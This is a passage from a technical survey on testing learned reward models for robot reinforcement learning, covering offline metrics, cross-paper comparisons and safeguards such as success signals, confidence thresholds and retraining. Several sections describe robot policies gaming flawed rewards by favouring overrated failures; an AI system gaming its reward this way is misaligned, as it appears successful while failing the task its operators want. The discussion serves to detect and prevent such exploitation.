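| Guided failures | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| **Total** | **35** | | **140** |

More than half of the collection time goes to testing, which leaves nearly six hours for training the robot. A four-hour simulation set-up would use most of that. With only 20 test rollouts, the laboratory should compare just two or three versions of the reward model, because the best score among many versions could easily be due to chance.

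## Testing the reward model and training a robot with it

Four tests can show whether a reward model is good enough to train a robot. Each needs more data than the one before it, so a team can drop a model that fails one test without collecting data for the next.

| Test | Data needed | Measure | What a bad model can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame order | Successes | VOC | Reward elapsed time or the arm's motion |
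| Ranking | Attempts of mixed quality at the same task | Kendall's tau | Rank correctly by tiny margins |
| Separation | Successes and failures | ROC-AUC and the average gap in score | Miss a rare type of failure |
| Failure types | Real failures, sorted by type, from policies outside the training data | ROC-AUC for each type | Misjudge behaviour that first appears during robot training |

The frame-order test comes first because it needs only successful trajectories, which every laboratory has, but it catches only badly broken models. Suppose a robot spills nuts while pouring them from a cup into a bowl. Model P follows the motion of the cup, while model Q also responds to where the nuts land. The table shows the progress each model predicts at five moments, with the spill occurring after the third.

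| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, success | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| P, spill | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Q, success | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Q, spill | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

P has a VOC of 1.0 on the success, and Q has 0.9. But if the robot's reward is the change in predicted progress, both give 0.8 for the success, while P gives 0.75 for the spill and Q gives 0.

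VOC can also favor the worse of two real models. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on RoboFAC, the failure dataset from Ye and colleagues, and compared it with Robometer, which they left unchanged. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had a higher VOC than Robometer (0.73 against 0.65) but a lower tau (0.10 against 0.44). Its final scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.008 on average, against 0.14 for Robometer.

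The ranking test should score each attempt in a way that matches the reward the robot will receive in training. If training adds up the predicted progress at every step, the test should use the average prediction over the attempt. If the reward is the change in progress, the total is the last prediction minus the first, so the test should use the final prediction. An attempt that reaches 0.8 early and ends at 0.1 scores well on the average but poorly on the final prediction.

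Another useful check doesn't require videos of failed attempts. Liang and colleagues randomly selected a set of tasks and paired each successful video with the instructions for all the other tasks in the set. A good model should give high scores only when the video and instruction match.

### Testing each type of failure

Averages can hide types of failure that a model doesn't recognise. The *RoboFailAtlas* model's F1 score for naming failure types is 0.94 when all labels are pooled, which gives common types more weight, but 0.81 when every type counts equally. Robometer's F1 score for detecting failures is 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel.

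Small groups make these figures uncertain. With 20 spills and 20 successes, a measured ROC-AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the true value could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. A sample this size is enough to spot a model whose scores don't reflect spills, but not to choose between two decent models.

The test failures should also come from policies that supplied none of the training data, as in Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' work. The *RoboFailAtlas* test trajectories instead come from the same policy, simulator and 50 tasks as its training data, so high scores on them show that the model can judge new attempts at familiar tasks.

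### Why results differ between papers

Several reward models appear in more than one comparison, and their scores vary widely from one comparison to another. The first column of numbers below comes from the DenseReward test set, and the other two come from the RoboFailAtlas test set.

| Model | Progress error, DenseReward set | Progress error, RoboFailAtlas set | ROC-AUC, RoboFailAtlas set |
|---|---|---|---|
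| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.336 | 0.640 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.748 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.275 | 0.254 | 0.543 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.230 | 0.256 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, no reward training | 0.289 | – | – |
| RoboFailAtlas model | – | 0.096 | 0.995 |

DenseReward's error is four times as high on other datasets as on its own. Although Robometer was trained on about a million trajectories, it does worse on the DenseReward set than the VLM it was built from.

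Different definitions of progress explain part of this. On successful trajectories, Robometer learns the fraction of time elapsed, t/T. DenseReward's labels rise during an attempt and decay after a failure, while *RoboFailAtlas* counts completed steps. On a successful task with four equally long steps, a steady rise differs from the step count by 0.125 on average, even if both are correct. The gap is wider when the robot misses a grasp, because DenseReward's label rises as the arm approaches, while RoboFailAtlas gives no credit for moving an empty gripper. About 70% of the RoboFailAtlas test trajectories are failures, so such differences could account for much of DenseReward's error.

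The errors on LIBERO also look suspicious. Robometer was trained on LIBERO, and Fang and colleagues list no LIBERO failures in their dataset statistics, yet its error on the LIBERO part of their test was 0.468. If the labels rise evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 0.5, and one that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Robometer should do much better than either on successful demonstrations, so the labels or the way the team queried the model may have caused much of the error.

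Different definitions are less likely to explain the low ROC-AUC figures, because a completed task should normally end with a higher score than a failed one under any of them. DenseReward learns to give jerky successes lower scores, which could slightly reduce its ROC-AUC, but Robometer has no such rule.

The outside models therefore seem to have real difficulty with these trajectories, probably because the tasks and simulator are less like their training data. The comparison also favours the RoboFailAtlas model, which has an output trained to predict success, while the team judged the others by their last progress score. Robometer has a success output too, but the comparison appears not to use it. DenseReward receives only three frames, while the others receive up to eight.

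The choice of measure also changes which model looks better. RoboReward has a lower progress error than Robometer on both test sets, but its ROC-AUC is close to chance. A model that gives most attempts a middling score can have a modest error without separating successes from failures.

A team can find out how much of an error comes from the definition by fitting a rising curve from the model's scores to the team's own labels on one set of rollouts, then measuring the error on another. If the error stays high, a different scale isn't the main cause. Each team's model performs best on its own test set, so a local test like this is a better basis for choosing a model than published errors.

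### Do offline scores predict robot success?

Two studies measured how well offline scores correlate with the success of policies trained on the reward. One found a strong correlation and the other a weak one.

| | Lee and colleagues | Thiruvenkadam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks | Three in the Robomimic simulator | Three on a real arm |
| Reward models | One model at several stages of training, including before it | Robometer and its four adapted versions |
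| Offline measure | Progress error on the same simulated tasks | Kendall's tau on rollouts from two other policies |
| Reward in training | The learned reward alone | The learned reward plus a person's success label |
| Correlation | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The second figure comes from 15 pairs of a reward and a task. Its p-value is 0.139, meaning that if there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 14% of the time. Treating the 15 pairs as independent gives a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.76, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. The correlation for ROC-AUC was no stronger, at 0.24.

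The range of models probably explains much of the difference. Lee and colleagues included a model with no reward training and others that had nearly finished it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues started from a model that already worked and used the adapted versions that did best offline. A narrower range weakens a correlation even if the relationship is the same. For example, if the offline scores in the first study had been a third as spread out, with the same slope and noise, the correlation would have fallen from 0.83 to about 0.44.

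The real-robot results were also noisier. Each success rate came from one trained policy and 20 trials, and at a true rate of 50% the trials alone give a standard error of 11 percentage points. The success label gave every policy some correct information, which may have reduced the effect of a poor reward. The calculation also pools three tasks, so part of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty rather than from the reward model.

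Offline tests are therefore better for rejecting a bad reward than for choosing among good ones. In the real-robot study, only unadapted Robometer on cup stacking scored poorly on both offline measures, and the policy trained on it collapsed. A high score does not guarantee a better policy, since the success classifier in *RoboFailAtlas* was nearly perfect but barely improved its policy. A laboratory can use the four tests to narrow the candidates to two or three models, then compare those in short training runs.

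### How training finds the reward model's errors

An offline test uses a fixed set of rollouts, but a policy in training changes its behavior in response to the reward. If the reward model overrates some kind of failure, the policy gets more reward by failing that way and does so more often.

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) recall a standard result that shows how quickly this can happen. If training maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its previous version, the best new policy multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(A/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here A is the action's advantage, or how much more reward it brings than the average, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

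The same formula applies to whole attempts. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of attempts, fails in 2% in a way that the reward model overrates, and fails in the other 88% in ways that the model correctly scores at 0. Successes score 0.8 and the overrated failures score 0.96. With β at 0.267, each round of training multiplies the weight of a success by 20 and that of an overrated failure by about 36.

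| Round | Successes | Overrated failures | Other failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 24% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 59% | 39% | 1% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.89 |

The average score rises throughout, but the success rate peaks in the second round and then falls. If the two outcomes had received the same score, both would have become more common, and successes would have stayed five times as frequent as the other outcome. A small overestimate of the other outcome's score is enough to change that ratio.

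The error would have been easy to miss before training. About two-thirds of test sets with 20 rollouts from the starting policy would contain no overrated failure. Real training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never shows. In the study by Tien and colleagues, for example, the policy learned to fold its arm and spin.

Robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 report several related cases:

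- *CriticHack* provides the clearest one, the rise in wrong-drawer failures after training on Robometer's reward.
- RoboReward's false successes reinforced the wrong behaviour when Liang and colleagues trained a robot with it.
- The cup-stacking collapse may be another case, although misleading scores can also disrupt training without the policy finding any consistent trick.
- A Robometer reward held back learning when a two-armed robot had to pass an object from one hand to the other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, found that the resulting policy succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, compared with 14 for a policy trained on a plain success signal. They blame unreliable progress estimates.

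VLMs that haven't been trained as reward models make mistakes that a policy could exploit. Lee and colleagues asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to describe the video of the closed drawer, which it had given the top score. Its description said that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled. The model had apparently filled in what usually happens, so a stricter scoring rule alone wouldn't have fixed the mistake.

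### Adding a true success signal

One safeguard is to combine the learned reward with a success signal from a person, a sensor or the simulator. Whether this prevents the robot from exploiting errors in the learned reward depends on how the two are combined.

With the capped progress reward that Fang and colleagues used in simulation, every success earns at least 1 and every failure at most 1, ignoring discounting. The robot therefore can't gain by choosing a failure over a success, even if the learned reward rates that failure too highly. However, the learned reward can still lead the robot to prefer a worse failure to a better one.

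The usual DSRL reward of predicted progress minus 1 per step gives no such guarantee, even though the 1 isn't subtracted on the last step of a successful attempt. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 20 steps, with predicted progress averaging 0.5 over the first 19 steps and reaching 1 on the last. Its return is 19 × (−0.5) + 1 = −8.5. Another attempt fails after 50 steps, but the model predicts progress of 0.9 throughout, so its return is higher, at 50 × (−0.1) = −5. With the success signal alone, the successful attempt would correctly have the higher return, −19 compared with −50.

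Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used a reward of this kind, so a person's success labels didn't prevent the collapse on cup stacking. A team can strengthen the success signal with a bonus larger than any possible progress total. It can also reward the change in progress, which gives the robot nothing for staying in a state that the model overrates.

A success signal alone works well when the robot succeeds fairly often. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, 90 practice attempts with this signal raised the number of successful drawer openings from 10 to 23 in 30 trials. On folding clothes, a three-stage task that the robot rarely completed by chance, successes rose only from 2 to 7. A progress reward is most valuable on tasks like this, but these are also the tasks where the success signal least often corrects the progress reward's errors.

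### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

RARM, the Reference-Anchored Reward Model, gives no reward when it can't match the robot's behaviour to a successful demonstration. It learns from ordinary videos and needs no failed attempts, robot data or progress labels.

It is trained to compare five-frame clips. Clips from the same part of a video should get a high similarity score, and clips from other parts, from other videos, or played backwards should get a low one. Reversed video therefore helps here too, but it teaches the model the direction of motion and doesn't represent a failed attempt.

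For a new task, a person supplies one successful demonstration. RARM then computes the reward in four steps:

1. Cut the demonstration into overlapping clips, and give each one a progress value from 0 to 1 according to its position.
2. Compare the robot's latest clip with all of them and find the best match.
3. Accept the match only if its similarity reaches a threshold, which RARM sets in advance by comparing the demonstration with itself.
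4. Give a reward of 1 if an accepted match has higher progress than any earlier one, and 0 otherwise.

The next table applies this to a robot that drops a cup and picks it up again. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is 0.7 for every clip.

| Event | Progress of best match | Similarity | Accepted progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lifts the cup | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cup slips | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
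| Robot lifts it again | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Robot carries it to the plate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The slip earns no reward because the match is too weak. Lifting the cup a second time earns none either, so the robot can't collect reward by repeatedly dropping and lifting it. But RARM never subtracts reward for a drop, and it can't rank one failure below another that reached the same point.

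Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. For every model, they assigned a reward of 1 each time the predicted progress reached a new high. Under RARM, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one, compared with 88% under Robometer and 97% under GVL. Without its confidence threshold, RARM gave the failed attempt 1.89 times the reward of the successful one. The effect is large, but it comes from a single pair of videos. In two simulated tasks, policies also learned less well when the team removed the threshold or made it too strict.

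They then trained π0 with DSRL on a real two-armed robot. The table gives successes in 30 trials after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Starting policy | Success signal | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up the eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM did best on all four tasks, and its lead on folding clothes is too large for variation between trials alone to explain. But each figure appears to come from a single trained policy. The real-robot test didn't include RARM without its threshold, so the result is stronger evidence for the whole method than for the threshold. RARM also used a demonstration of each task, while Robometer doesn't use one.

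A confidence threshold only helps if the model's confidence is low when it's wrong. RARM measures visual similarity, so a loose grip that looks firm may pass. It also has trouble with repeated movements, because the same view can occur at several stages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave open how to handle a robot that finds a different way to do the task.

### Retraining on the policy's own failures

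The third safeguard is to retrain the reward model on the policy's current behavior. RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues used to train π\*0.6, does something similar with a *value function*, which predicts how much reward is still to come.

One round works as follows:

1. The robot practises the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
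2. The team retrains the value function on all the data for the task so far, including the new failures.
3. The value function labels each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold for the task.
4. The team retrains the policy on all the actions with these labels as an extra input. When the robot next runs, that input asks for the better kind.

The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. On a successful attempt, the value function therefore learns to predict the number of steps left. Suppose it predicts 300 steps left, then 200 after the robot takes 50 steps. The advantage of those 50 steps is −50 − 200 + 300 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead fumbles during those steps and the prediction rises to 330, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 300 = −80.

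This limits how long an error can go unnoticed. In the example with overrated failures, a person labelling the attempts after the first round would find that about 20% of all attempts were failures of this kind, and the next value function would learn to score them lower. The team also restarts both networks from their pretrained versions each round, because this helped avoid drift.

RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in folding varied laundry and making espresso. The resulting policies made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Amin and colleagues found that one round of RECAP was often enough for a large improvement.

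These are among the strongest results from learning on real robots, but the better value function was only one contributor. The policy also learned from new attempts and expert corrections, and it started from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Tien and colleagues found that retraining doesn't always work, so a laboratory should rerun the offline tests after every update.

### When to stop a run

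A team should decide before training how often to evaluate the policy and what would make it stop. The cases above suggest these warning signs, although the exact limits are a matter of judgement:

- **Reward rises but real success doesn't.** A person should judge about 20 evaluation attempts at regular intervals without seeing the reward.
- **Success falls well below the starting rate.** If the starting policy succeeds 45% of the time, chance alone produces four or fewer successes in 20 about 2% of the time. Over ten evaluations, the risk of at least one false alarm grows to about 17%, so it makes sense to run another 20 attempts before giving up.
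- **Failures appear among the highest-scoring attempts.** Watching the top ten recordings from each session takes a few minutes and finds exploited errors faster than watching a random sample.
- **One type of failure becomes more common.** Overall success can improve at the same time, as it did in *CriticHack*, so the team needs to count failures by type.
- **Predicted progress is high before the robot has done anything.** This happened in the cup-stacking task, and a team can check for it before training starts.
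- **The success detector is often wrong.** This happened with RoboReward in the bowl and corn tasks.
- **A confidence threshold rejects nearly every match.** The robot then learns almost nothing from the progress reward, and may need a new demonstration or camera position.

Dangerous behaviour, such as hitting the table hard, should stop the robot at once, whatever the reward. After any stop, the team can go back to the last policy that human judges rated well. It should label the new failures and split them between the training data and the test set, so that the next reward model has to pass a test that includes the error the policy exposed.
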